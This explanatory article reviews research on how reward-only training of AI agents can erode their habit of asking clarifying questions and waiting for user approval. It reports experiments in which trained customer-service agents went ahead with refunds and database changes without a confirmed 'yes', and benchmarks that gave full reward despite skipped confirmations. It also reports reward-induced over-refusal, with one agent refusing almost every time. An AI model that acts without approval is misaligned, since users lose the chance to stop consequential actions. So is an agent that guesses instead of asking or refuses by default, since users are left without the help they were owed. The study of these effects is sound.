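# Training AI agents without a user present and deploying them under user approval

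## Training episodes and approval settings

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can run a command, edit a file or search the web, then look at the result and choose its next step. Developers teach models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software strengthens the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the final score, is an episode. The environment is the simulated setting of that episode (the task, the tools and the scoring rule), and the score is the reward.

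Much of this training takes place without a user present. The model is given an instruction, works alone and receives a score at the end. The same model is then deployed in products where a user can answer its questions or refuse its actions. The concern is that a model trained on thousands of tasks with no one to consult will consult users less when they are available. Coding agents are the easiest case to study because researchers have published whole training environments and the makers of two widely used products document their approval rules in detail.

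### A coding episode, step by step

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes one such environment in enough detail to follow an episode from start to finish. The researchers, most of whom worked at the cloud company Nebius, trained an openly available model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on bugs from real Python projects. Each task consists of the project's code repository as it stood before the fix, the text of the GitHub issue that reported the bug, and a set of tests. In one example, a user of the chemistry library DeepChem complained that after he removed one row from a ten-row dataset, the library still reported ten rows. The fix added a single line, and the test repeats the removal and checks that the library reports nine rows.

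The software first copies the repository into a sandbox, a container that keeps the agent's commands from damaging anything outside it. The model reads the issue and replies with some reasoning and exactly one command. The container runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a "submit" command or reaches the turn limit, which Golubev and colleagues set at 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. In a typical attempt, the model lists the files, writes a short script to reproduce the bug, edits the code and reruns the script. When the attempt ends, the software runs the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Attempts longer than ten turns incur a deduction that grows steadily to a full point at the limit. Together with a preliminary round of fine-tuning on the model's own successes, this training raised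 its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 such problems, from 11% to 39%.

The DeepChem episode is fully autonomous, which means that no person, real or simulated, can answer the agent or approve its actions. The standing instructions include the line "Do not ask any questions to the environment" and explain that the environment is an automated system that only executes commands. A reply with a question and no command produces a formatting error. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a similar environment for programs that a verifier can check. There, an agent that sends such a reply receives an automatic message telling it to continue with a valid action, loses a turn from its budget and collects a mark towards a penalty. Other training software may treat a message without a command as the end of the work and run the tests on a half-finished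 repository.

Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. The tasks they removed included some with unclear issue descriptions and some that would have forced the agent to guess a particular name in the code. This filtering is sensible when nobody is available to clarify the task, but it also removes many of the tasks on which the agent would have had good reason to ask a question.

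Asking permission makes even less sense in such an episode, because the repository is a throwaway copy with nothing to protect. To collect the model's first attempts, the team showed the untrained model a worked example, which includes advice that mentions `git reset --hard`, a command that discards all uncommitted changes, as a handy way to start over. It is handy in a container, but on a programmer's own machine it can destroy hours of work. One of the products below blocks the command by default in its automatically reviewed mode.

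The team acknowledges that an all-or-nothing reward has the side effect of encouraging the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. They think agents should know when to give up. Asking for help would be another option, but the environment offers neither.

### What the products allow

The harness is the software between a model and its user. It gives the model its tools, runs its actions and shows prompts to the user. It also applies the approval setting, the rule about which actions need permission and who or what grants it. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists the settings for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists those for its rival agent, Codex. Both products offer a wide range of settings, which the table orders from most to least supervised, though the two products do not match exactly.

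| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | Who decides on a request for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Manual mode: a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network access | "Untrusted" policy: a prompt before commands outside a known-safe set | The user |
| Approval of a plan | Plan mode: the agent explores and proposes, and edits wait for the user's approval | Read-only mode, for discussion and planning; edits and commands need approval | The user |
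| Approval at a boundary | "Accept edits" mode: file edits and common file commands run freely in the working folder | "On-request" policy: free work in the workspace, a prompt to leave it or use the network | The user |
| Automated review | Auto mode: a second model, the classifier, reviews actions | Auto-review: a reviewer agent takes the requests that would have gone to the user | A model |
| No prompts | "Bypass permissions" mode: almost everything runs at once | "Never" policy, with or without a sandbox | Nobody |
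| No interface | Non-interactive runs: calls that need approval fail unless the user arranged approval beforehand | Non-interactive runs, for scripts and automated pipelines | Rules set in advance |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates two controls. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask before going further. An agent that asks less often therefore doesn't always have wider powers. Under the "never" policy, a Codex agent in a read-only sandbox never asks for approval, but it can't change anything. Under the same policy without a sandbox, it has free access to the machine.

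The approval setting can also change during a session. A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke while the agent is working. When users approve a plan, they also choose in the same prompt whether to check each later edit themselves or leave the checking to the classifier. The classifier blocks actions such as deployments to production and mass deletion in cloud storage. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the harness goes back to prompting the user. When the reviewer takes over at the Codex boundary, the agent's own limits stay the same, and the only difference is who looks at the request, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

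The same model's request for permission may therefore go to a person, go to a second model, or be refused automatically, depending on the approval setting. Fully autonomous training episodes resemble only the settings at the bottom of the table, and only partly, because the files in deployment are real.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a more general scale based on the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks the user for preferences and direction. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who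 can read a log and use an emergency switch.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, and they argue that this choice is separate from capability. A highly capable agent can still consult its user before every step if its developer wants that. They illustrate this by describing one imaginary agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request. On this scale the coding episode is at level 5, while most of the settings in the table call for a lower level. If they are right that autonomy is a design decision, a developer who trains only in fully autonomous episodes may be making part of that decision unintentionally. Whether this happens is an empirical question that their framework does not settle.

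### Asking what and asking whether

A clarifying question is a request for information the agent lacks. If a user tells an agent to delete the old customer database and the server holds two that fit the description, the agent can ask, "Which one do you mean?" A confirmation is a request for permission to take an action the agent already knows how to take. If only one database fits and the agent knows the command that deletes it, the agent can still ask, "This will erase 40,000 records for good. Shall I go ahead?" Answering one question does not answer the other, since a user who has picked out the right database may still want a backup before the agent deletes it.

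Feng and colleagues distinguish levels 3 and 4 in a similar way, using a hypothetical agent that has to write a report. At level 3 it may ask the user what the report should contain, and at level 4 it picks a format itself and only asks the user to sign off.

An agent can keep the habit of asking for clarification and lose the habit of asking for confirmation. Clarifying helps the agent complete the task correctly, so a reward for completing the task can favour it, at least where somebody answers. Confirming a step that the agent would have got right anyway does not improve the result. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports agents that act without confirmation after training with simulated users (language models playing the person the agent works for), so having a user to talk to in training was not enough to preserve the habit of confirming.

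The products also treat permission decisions and clarifying questions separately. Claude Code's auto mode sends permission decisions to the classifier and also nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. A stricter mode for automated pipelines refuses every action that would need a prompt and also disables the tool for asking the user questions.

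The model's own tendency to check with the user matters even when the harness handles confirmation, because the harness works from general rules that leave gaps. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so a prompt in Manual mode appears whether or not the model would have asked. But in "accept edits" mode, the command that deletes a file runs without a prompt anywhere in the working folder. If the customer database is an ordinary file in that folder, only the model's tendency to check protects it from deletion. OpenAI argues on its alignment blog for having a separate model review actions, partly because the main agent is optimised to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The passage gives no measurements to support this, but the argument does suggest that the harness's enforcement and the model's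 habits are hard to separate.

### Two questions, and what developers disclose

Does training in fully autonomous episodes cause agents to ask and confirm less? If so, would training under varied approval settings prevent this? Even if autonomous training does have this effect, varied settings might not prevent it, and clearer instructions at the time of use or a stricter harness might work as well. Varied settings might also teach agents something useful even if autonomous training does no harm.

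Showing a loss requires comparing the same model before and after training, in situations where somebody could have answered its questions. Showing a remedy requires comparing two training runs that differ in little besides their approval settings. Figures from deployed products provide neither comparison. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents sought clarification only 1–2% of the time. Training without users is one possible explanation, but the harness may have included instructions not to stop, or the models may never have asked much even before training. Some of the corrections may also concern mistakes that asking would not have prevented.

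A user can be added to an episode with ordinary techniques. In King and Flanigan's benchmark, the agent has an extra action that sends a message to the user, and a second language model that has read the full issue text writes the reply. The agent starts with a vaguer request and has to ask for the missing details. A training environment could do the same, but it would require running another model and checking that it simulates the user faithfully.

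Developers disclose little about the share of their training episodes that include a user. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, is more open than most. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, to reduce the mismatch between training and use. The company also tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts and interruptions. Its benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real sessions, has a median task description of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, so the agent has plenty to ask about. The report breaks its training tasks down by category, but its main text gives no figure for episodes in which someone could reply.

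Other developers also break down their training by type of work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists code debugging, terminal operations, web development and general tool use, and reports that the coding agent trained in about 120,000 environments. That figure shows the scale of the training but not whether a user was present. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on coding, search and tool use, the last in more than 150 simulated domains with user instructions that arrive over several turns. Some commercial training therefore includes users, but a user who gives a series of instructions may not answer the agent's questions or be able to refuse approval.

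Outsiders have to guess how an agent was trained from its behaviour. The benchmark study *ClarEval* (2026) found coding agents that asked questions one at a time and learned little from each, and interpreted this as a sign that their training lacked simulated users. That is a reasonable guess, but a model trained with users could also ask questions badly if its reward didn't penalise wasting their time.

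## Why rewarding only the finished task discourages asking

The argument that autonomous training wears away asking begins with the step that turns scores into changes in the model. A prominent method for that step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The training software compares each attempt with a group of others at the same task and computes its advantage:

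advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The formula uses only each attempt's reward.

### Eight attempts at an ambiguous task

Suppose a GitHub issue requests that exported files have the date in their names but doesn't specify whether the year or the day comes first. The hidden tests accept only one order. The model makes eight attempts. In six, it picks an order, and three of the picks are right. In the other two, it writes a message asking which order the user wants. Nobody replies, the software treats the message as the end of the work, and the tests fail. The group's mean reward is 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484.

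| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed right | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Guessed wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Asked | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |

A question and a wrong guess receive the same negative advantage. Half of the six guesses were right, so the average advantage is +0.26 for guesses and −0.77 for the two questions. The update therefore makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to ask, on a task where most users would have preferred the question.

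This happens even when guesses rarely succeed. If only one of the six guesses had been right, guessing would still average +0.13 and asking −0.38. If none had been right, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would have no effect on the model. The pressure against asking therefore comes only from tasks that a guess can sometimes solve.

The example assumes that a question ends the episode. In Golubev and colleagues' environment, a question only uses up a turn, so the reward still discourages asking, but less strongly.

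The result would reverse if a user answered. If both questions had been answered and both attempts had then passed, asking would have an advantage of +0.77 and guessing an average advantage of −0.26. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes training with a user who answers, in dialogues where the user has referred to an object ambiguously and can say which one they meant. The model first learned when to ask by imitating correct examples. It kept asking questions under GRPO in every training run, although in one run it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 episodes.

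Even with a user present, the training signal is crude because GRPO applies one advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. If the agent asks a good question and then fails because of an unrelated bug, training makes both the question and the bug less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes this problem in medical agents whose reward is the value of the final decision minus a fixed penalty for each question. Nothing in this reward identifies which question changed the decision, so a model may learn to ask one question and then decide. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a separate reward for each clarifying question, applied only to the turn in which the agent asked it.

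### Why confirmation fares worse

Training with a user who can answer does much less to encourage an agent to ask for confirmation. If a customer-service agent checks with the customer before issuing the right refund and the customer says yes, a reward based only on the final database is the same as if the agent hadn't asked.

Confirming can still earn the agent reward when it has misunderstood and the customer says no. But the agent misunderstands less often as it gets better at the task, so successful training reduces the reward for confirming.

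Each confirmation also adds a turn, and if long attempts lose points, GRPO can turn a tiny deduction into a strong signal. Suppose all eight attempts leave the database correct, but four confirm first and each lose 0.01 for the extra turn. The mean reward is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the attempts that confirmed get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. That gap is about as wide as the one between a right and a wrong guess in the date example.

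Agents can run out of turns in practice. In one set of booking tasks from *Not Every User Says It All*, the agent had 16 turns, and some of the user's sentences never reached it. The models trained with existing methods used all 16 turns in 47–55% of the dialogues.

The same researchers trained agents on retail tasks with a reward that checks only the final database, and the agents asked for confirmation less often, as the next section describes. Questions that helped complete the task declined less. When an order number or email address didn't reach the agent during training, it asked for the missing detail in 76% of cases. The user filled most of these gaps by repeating the information.

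Some decline in asking would be an improvement. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a question is worth asking. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. Acting at once is often better when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. On a benchmark of household tasks, an agent that followed the rule asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, and satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model.

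Their calculation includes the harm a wrong action would do to the user. If a command erases customer records, that harm may be enormous, so even a small chance of error would justify asking for confirmation. In a training episode, the records are a disposable copy and the harm is effectively zero. An agent that learns to stop asking there is behaving correctly for the episode, but possibly not for the product.

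### Where the argument could fail

GRPO can only penalise what the model does during training, so if the model never asks a question, no question receives a negative advantage. In the coding environment described earlier, the model is told not to ask, and a model that obeys will produce few questions to penalise. The habit of asking could still weaken indirectly, because the same weights produce the model's behaviour in every setting, and training in one setting can change behaviour in another. But developers often add a term to the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits this drift.

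Asking is also hard to teach because it is rare. *Not Every User Says It All* reports an exploratory experiment with a bonus of 0.1 for moves that repair a gap in the conversation, such as asking for missing information. A bonus matters only when some attempts in a group earn it and others don't. This one produced a signal distinct from the task reward in 6.6% of groups, and a stricter bonus, for repairs that recovered a lost detail, did so in 1.9%. Neither bonus changed the agent's behaviour.

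Golubev and colleagues filtered out unclear tasks, which removes some of the episodes in which a lucky guess would have earned more reward than asking. Learning not to ask is reasonable on the clear tasks that remain, but the model may apply that lesson to unclear tasks too.

A model may also learn to avoid asking questions only when no user is present, rather than in every situation. Training episodes often contain signs that nobody will answer, such as an instruction forbidding questions, and a model could come to depend on those signs and behave differently in a conversation. How well it separates the two situations would depend on how different they look. Training in the same harness that customers use, as Cursor does, makes the model's skills transfer better, but it may also remove some of the signs that distinguish a training episode from a session with a user.

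Finally, a developer can follow reinforcement learning on tasks with conversations in which asking earns a reward, or mix such conversations in from the start. A decline in asking measured halfway through training may therefore not appear in the finished model.

### What happens to "I don't know"

Question answering offers a partial test of the argument. A model that replies "I don't know" to a maths problem is in a similar position to the agent that asks about the date format, since it scores zero while a guess might score one. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used this scoring to train four open models on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older method that does not compare attempts within a group, but the incentive is the same. They then tested the models on questions for which "I don't know" was the right reply.

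After training, the models gave that reply less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards. Another set contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, so the decline extended beyond maths. That counts against the idea that models learn to stop refusing only in the training setting. It isn't conclusive, because the tests asked for answers in the same format as the training problems and little in the prompt indicated a new situation.

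Shi and colleagues also tried replacing 10% of the training problems with altered versions for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. One problem asks which number was erased from a run of consecutive numbers, given the average of those that remain. The altered version omits a key condition, so many answers fit. The model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture found that the problem had no unique solution and answered "I don't know".

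After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, far more than before any training. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. A smaller model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the tests included no answerable ones, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well. Because the researchers changed the mixture from the start, their result is more direct evidence that the loss can be prevented than that it can be repaired later.

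*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 20 models and more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer as posed. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark counts a request for clarification as a correct response, so it comes closer to measuring whether an agent asks questions.

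Their main result is that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, abstain on average 24 percentage points less often than the ordinary models they came from. The abstention rate fell from 66% to 46% for a version of Llama and from 71% to 43% for a version of Qwen. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it appears, because the developers fine-tuned both reasoning models on examples of reasoning rather than training them with reinforcement learning.

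The benchmark isolates the effect of reinforcement learning in only one model family, Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. After reinforcement learning, abstention fell from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These changes are small, especially since the model that judged the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. On questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included too few incomplete questions.

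One study found that reinforcement learning removed most refusals, and the other found almost no effect. The two studies used different training and measured refusals differently. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know", while *AbstentionBench* accepted any clear expression of doubt. Together, the results make it plausible that reinforcement learning reduces refusals, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

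### The price of a wrong answer

Later work changes the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes GRPO training in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering and abstaining therefore have the same expected reward when λ = p/(1 − p). The small Qwen model in the experiment was right about 70% of the time when it answered, which put this threshold at 2.34.

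Below the threshold, the model abstained on 1–3% of problems after training, about the same as the 2% before. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight tries. In the date example, where half the guesses are right, the penalty for a wrong guess would have to be a full point before an unanswered question scored as well on average as guessing. Ordinary task rewards include no extra penalty for wrong guesses.

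Rewarding abstention directly is just as hard to get right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led an untrained search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. GRPO's arithmetic may explain part of this. If seven attempts at a hard question fail and the eighth is a refusal rewarded with 0.05, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65, twice that of a right guess in the date example. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked for Shi and colleagues, but with these agents it produced either too many refusals or too few. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced false answers in two small models without much loss of accuracy.

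### A lost habit or a lost ability

A model that no longer notices gaps in a question needs different help from one that notices them but answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but fail to say so. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. Instructions to ask for clarification when a question was incomplete made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often.

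If an agent can still ask for clarification, instructions at the time of use could recover part of the habit without further training, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt would solve the underlying problem. More reasoning isn't a dependable fix either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

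### From answers to actions

Search agents are closer to coding agents because they use tools over several turns. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests models with a search tool that refuses to return results for unanswerable questions. Search-R1, an agent never rewarded in training for answering "unknown", abstained in under 1% of episodes. By contrast, the abstention rate of three general-purpose models rose from 24% to 84% when the tool refused.

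Search-R1's reward may not explain its result, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reached only 3% under the same conditions. An instruction in the prompt raised them to 17%. These comparisons are between models that differ in much besides their rewards, not between one model before and after training.

The incentive to guess carries over from question answering to agents whenever asking the user scores zero and a guess might succeed, but the effect is probably a different size. Saying "I don't know" ends an attempt, while asking can lead to a better one if somebody answers, so developers can reward asking in a way that pure question answering doesn't allow. Many unanswerable questions also have no answer that anyone could supply. *Abstain-R1* (2026) separates these from ambiguous requests, where the user usually knows the missing information.

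Asking for confirmation is even further from what *AbstentionBench* tests, because an agent could recognise every unanswerable question in it and still delete the correct database without approval. To measure whether an agent asks first, researchers have to give it a consequential action and a user whose approval it can wait for.

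## An experiment in which training removed confirmation

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken an agent's habit of confirming is a few lines in an appendix to *Not Every User Says It All*, which Han Bao and three colleagues released in October 2026. The paper is mainly about whether agents should train with users who leave out information, but the researchers also compared the same model before and after training. They found that the trained model had largely stopped waiting for the customer's approval. A simulated customer took part in every training episode, so the absence of a user can't be the cause.

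### The shop and the booking desk

The confirmation result comes from the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent works for an online shop and can look up, cancel or change orders and process returns and exchanges. The language model gpt-oss-120b plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the software compares the shop's database with the correct final state and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

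The shop's written policy requires confirmation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints the version from τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, which requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before any action that updates the database. The reward does not depend on following this rule. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the original benchmark, acknowledges that an agent can earn full reward after issuing a return without the customer's confirmation.

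The newer benchmark has the same gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 attempts at the retail tasks. The scoring didn't check whether the agent had obtained a valid confirmation, and in two attempts that earned full reward, the agent changed an address without one. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 conversations that earned a perfect score. That count includes lapses such as doing sums without the required calculator tool, so it isn't a rate of skipped confirmations.

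Bao and colleagues also used ToolWOZ, a set of tasks in which the agent books restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions for a simulated customer. They trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-4B (about 4 billion), on both benchmarks. The retail training used GRPO on 80 tasks and ran for 80 updates. Each update used eight attempts at each of eight tasks.

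### Hiding part of what the customer says

The researchers wanted to give the agent less information without changing the simulated customer's information or goals. They first tried a smaller model as the customer, but that changed several features of the conversation at once, and neither model size was consistently better for training the agent. They therefore kept the same simulated customer and hid some of its sentences from the agent.

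The software splits each customer reply into sentences and replaces some of them with "[inaudible]". At a masking rate of 40%, each sentence has a 40% chance of being replaced, but the customer's opening message is never masked. For example, if the agent asks which lamp a customer wants to return and she replies, "The green one. I bought it in March," the agent may see only "[inaudible] I bought it in March." The model playing the customer still has the full reply in its history and isn't told that any of it was masked. The agent can ask again or, in some cases, find the detail in the customer's account.

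Bao and colleagues trained agents at several masking rates, including zero, and tested them at 0%, 20% and 40%. They could therefore test an agent that had received every sentence in training on conversations with missing sentences.

### What the agent did without a "yes"

Masking also hides approvals. Suppose the agent proposes a refund to the customer's credit card and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says "Yes", but the agent sees only "[inaudible]". The agent can't tell whether the customer said "Yes", "No" or "Put it on my gift card instead", so the shop's policy requires it to ask again.

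Before training, the 4B model asked again in 74% of such cases and went ahead in 18%. After training with a customer whose sentences always arrived, it went ahead in 78%.

These figures measure whether the agent waits for approval, not whether it asks for it, so the trained agent may still have asked customers for permission. But asking doesn't protect anyone if the agent acts regardless of the answer, so confirmation had lost most of its value either way.

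The customer had agreed in all of these cases, so going ahead did what the customer wanted. The appendix doesn't give the same figures for hidden refusals. If nearly every proposal in training got a "yes", the agent may have learned to treat an unclear reply as probable consent. That guess would often be right in this shop, but the habit would be risky when actions can't be undone.

Bao and colleagues don't say how many hidden approvals they counted, and the percentages have no error bars. Their usual retail test ran 34 tasks three times. If each conversation contained one approval and masking hid 40% of them, there would be about 40 cases per agent, and a rise from 18% to 78% would be far too large to be due to chance. A bigger concern is that a second training run might have produced a different agent. Results from small tests can also vary between evaluations of the same agent. A trained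 2B agent had a success rate of 46.1% on the retail tasks in one evaluation and 37.3% in each of two repeats.

### Why the customer's presence did not protect confirmation

Bao and colleagues link the change to the database-only reward, which gives no credit for confirming a correct refund. That explains why training allowed the habit to fade, but not what caused it to fade. Approvals never went missing during training, so the agent never had occasion to ask for one again, and GRPO had no such question to penalise. The change must have been a side effect of something else the agent learned. A retail task usually requires a database update, so successful attempts tend to include the command that makes it, and training makes the agent more likely to issue that command. This tendency might then carry over to moments when approval hasn't arrived. The agent could also have learned that the reply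 to a proposal rarely matters, as suggested above.

Nobody has tested either explanation. An experiment could add customers who sometimes refuse or change their minds at the last moment, so that an agent that acted too soon would lose reward. The training objective included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but at the low weight the researchers used, it didn't preserve the behaviour.

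Simulated customers who volunteer too much information may also discourage agents from asking questions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests seven language models in the role of the user while keeping the agent the same. When the users disclosed more than they should have, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions per successful conversation and received the same reward. Training on those conversations would reinforce attempts with fewer questions, though the benchmark didn't measure what happens to a trained agent.

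The experiment didn't train any agents in fully autonomous episodes, so it can't show whether training without anyone present would weaken confirmation more, less or not at all.

### Missing facts and missing approvals

Agents in the same study handled missing facts more carefully. Bao and colleagues traced order numbers, email addresses, names and similar details through 5,210 training dialogues with 40% masking. Agents asked for lost details 76% of the time, as noted in the previous section, and eventually got 94% of them. Getting a missing detail took 1.4 extra turns but had no clear effect on the reward. In the 2.8% of dialogues where the agent never got a missing detail, the success rate was 28.9 points lower.

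This fits the argument that a task reward supports asking the questions needed to complete the task. An agent may be unable to process a return without the order number, but it can process one without the user's "yes". However, the 76% and the 78% describe different agents. The agent that asked for lost details was training with 40% masking, so it had many chances to learn that asking recovers them. The agent that ignored lost approvals had trained without masking. A fair comparison would measure how the same agent responds to lost details and lost approvals, before and after training.

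The appendix doesn't report whether the agent trained with masking also learned to ask again when an approval was lost. The reward did little to encourage this, because going ahead produced the correct database whenever the hidden reply was a "yes".

### Training with customers who are hard to hear

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training an agent with masked customers prepares it to serve them. They tried training with fixed masking rates, with a mixture of 0%, 20% and 40%, and with a curriculum that gradually raised the rate from 0% to 40%. The table gives success rates with no masking and then with 40% masking.

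| Training | Retail, 4B model | Bookings, 4B model | Bookings, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% / 32.0% | 77.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 40.7% |
| No masking | 53.9% / 41.2% | 85.5% / 74.6% | 74.9% / 63.7% |
| 40% masking | 47.1% / 39.2% | 85.9% / 74.8% | 71.2% / 62.1% |
| Mixture | 51.0% / 43.1% | 86.1% / 77.8% | 64.0% / 52.0% |
| Curriculum | 52.9% / 42.2% | 86.5% / 75.4% | 65.7% / 62.9% |

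Masking hurt every agent, and training with it didn't reliably help. The researchers express the benefit as the share of the loss that a training method recovers:

recovery = (new agent, masked − ordinary agent, masked) / (ordinary agent, unmasked − ordinary agent, masked)

The "ordinary agent" here is the one trained without masking. The mixture did best on bookings with the 4B model, where it recovered 29% of the gap, or (77.8 − 74.6) / (85.5 − 74.6). That result came from a single training run, and with the 2B model the same mixture did 11.7 points worse than training without masking. The mixture varied how much of the customer's reply arrived, not who could approve an action, so it is only a loose guide to mixing approval settings.

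Masked training did change how the conversations went. When nothing was hidden, customers said 28.7 sentences per retail dialogue to the agent trained with 40% masking, compared with 19.1 to the agent trained without it, and the dialogues took no more turns. The researchers interpret the extra sentences as a safeguard, because a detail is harder to lose if the customer gives it twice. The repetition also makes each conversation longer for the customer.

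### More questions, same success

The researchers then added an instruction to the booking tasks telling the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that it should ask for a repeat before making a booking call. The agent asked five times as often after a hidden sentence. With 40% masking, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, both within the noise.

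To find out why, they copied 150 booking conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each in several ways. Restoring the hidden reply improved the reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask once for a repeat at that point recovered 41% of this gain. Asking every time something was hidden recovered only 12%, and telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%.

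An audit later found that 45 of the 150 conversations were mislabelled. In most of these, masking hadn't hidden any required booking detail. In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, a single request at the right moment recovered only 25% of the gain.

The 4B agents were also poor at identifying which details they still needed. When the researchers asked them what the customer had not yet given, the agents named 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those they already had. The larger gpt-oss-120b named 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those it already had. An agent that confuses the two will waste many of its extra questions on details it has already received.

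Rewarding the right behaviour was also difficult. The small bonuses for repairing gaps, described in the previous section, changed neither behaviour nor success. Under the looser rule, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message. A reward for keeping an accurate written record of the conversation also failed, because the record's accuracy was unrelated to success within a group of attempts. Adding this reward changed the sign of the advantage for 13–17% of attempts.

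All of these failures concern success at the task. The researchers didn't test whether an instruction or a bonus would restore confirmation, so the failures don't rule that out. The prompt experiment is mildly encouraging, since one sentence of instruction made the agent ask more often, though the extra questions didn't improve the outcome.

### Crediting single turns

Bao and colleagues propose State-Grouped Policy Optimization (StaGPO). Before every action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has already tried. The training software uses these notes to find turns where different attempts at the same task reached the same situation. If at least three of the eight attempts reached it, the software compares what happened afterwards and gives each of those turns its own advantage, in addition to the usual one for the whole attempt.

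In the paper's worked example, three attempts reach a point where the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and later makes the booking. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. Each attempt's credit is its final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining turn. The failed attempt has a credit of 0, the average of the three is 0.544, and the standard deviation of the rewards across all eight attempts is 0.5. The turn where the agent skipped the question gets (0 − 0.544) / 0.5 = −1.09, which is added to the usual −1 for a failed attempt. Ordinary GRPO would have given every turn in that attempt −1.

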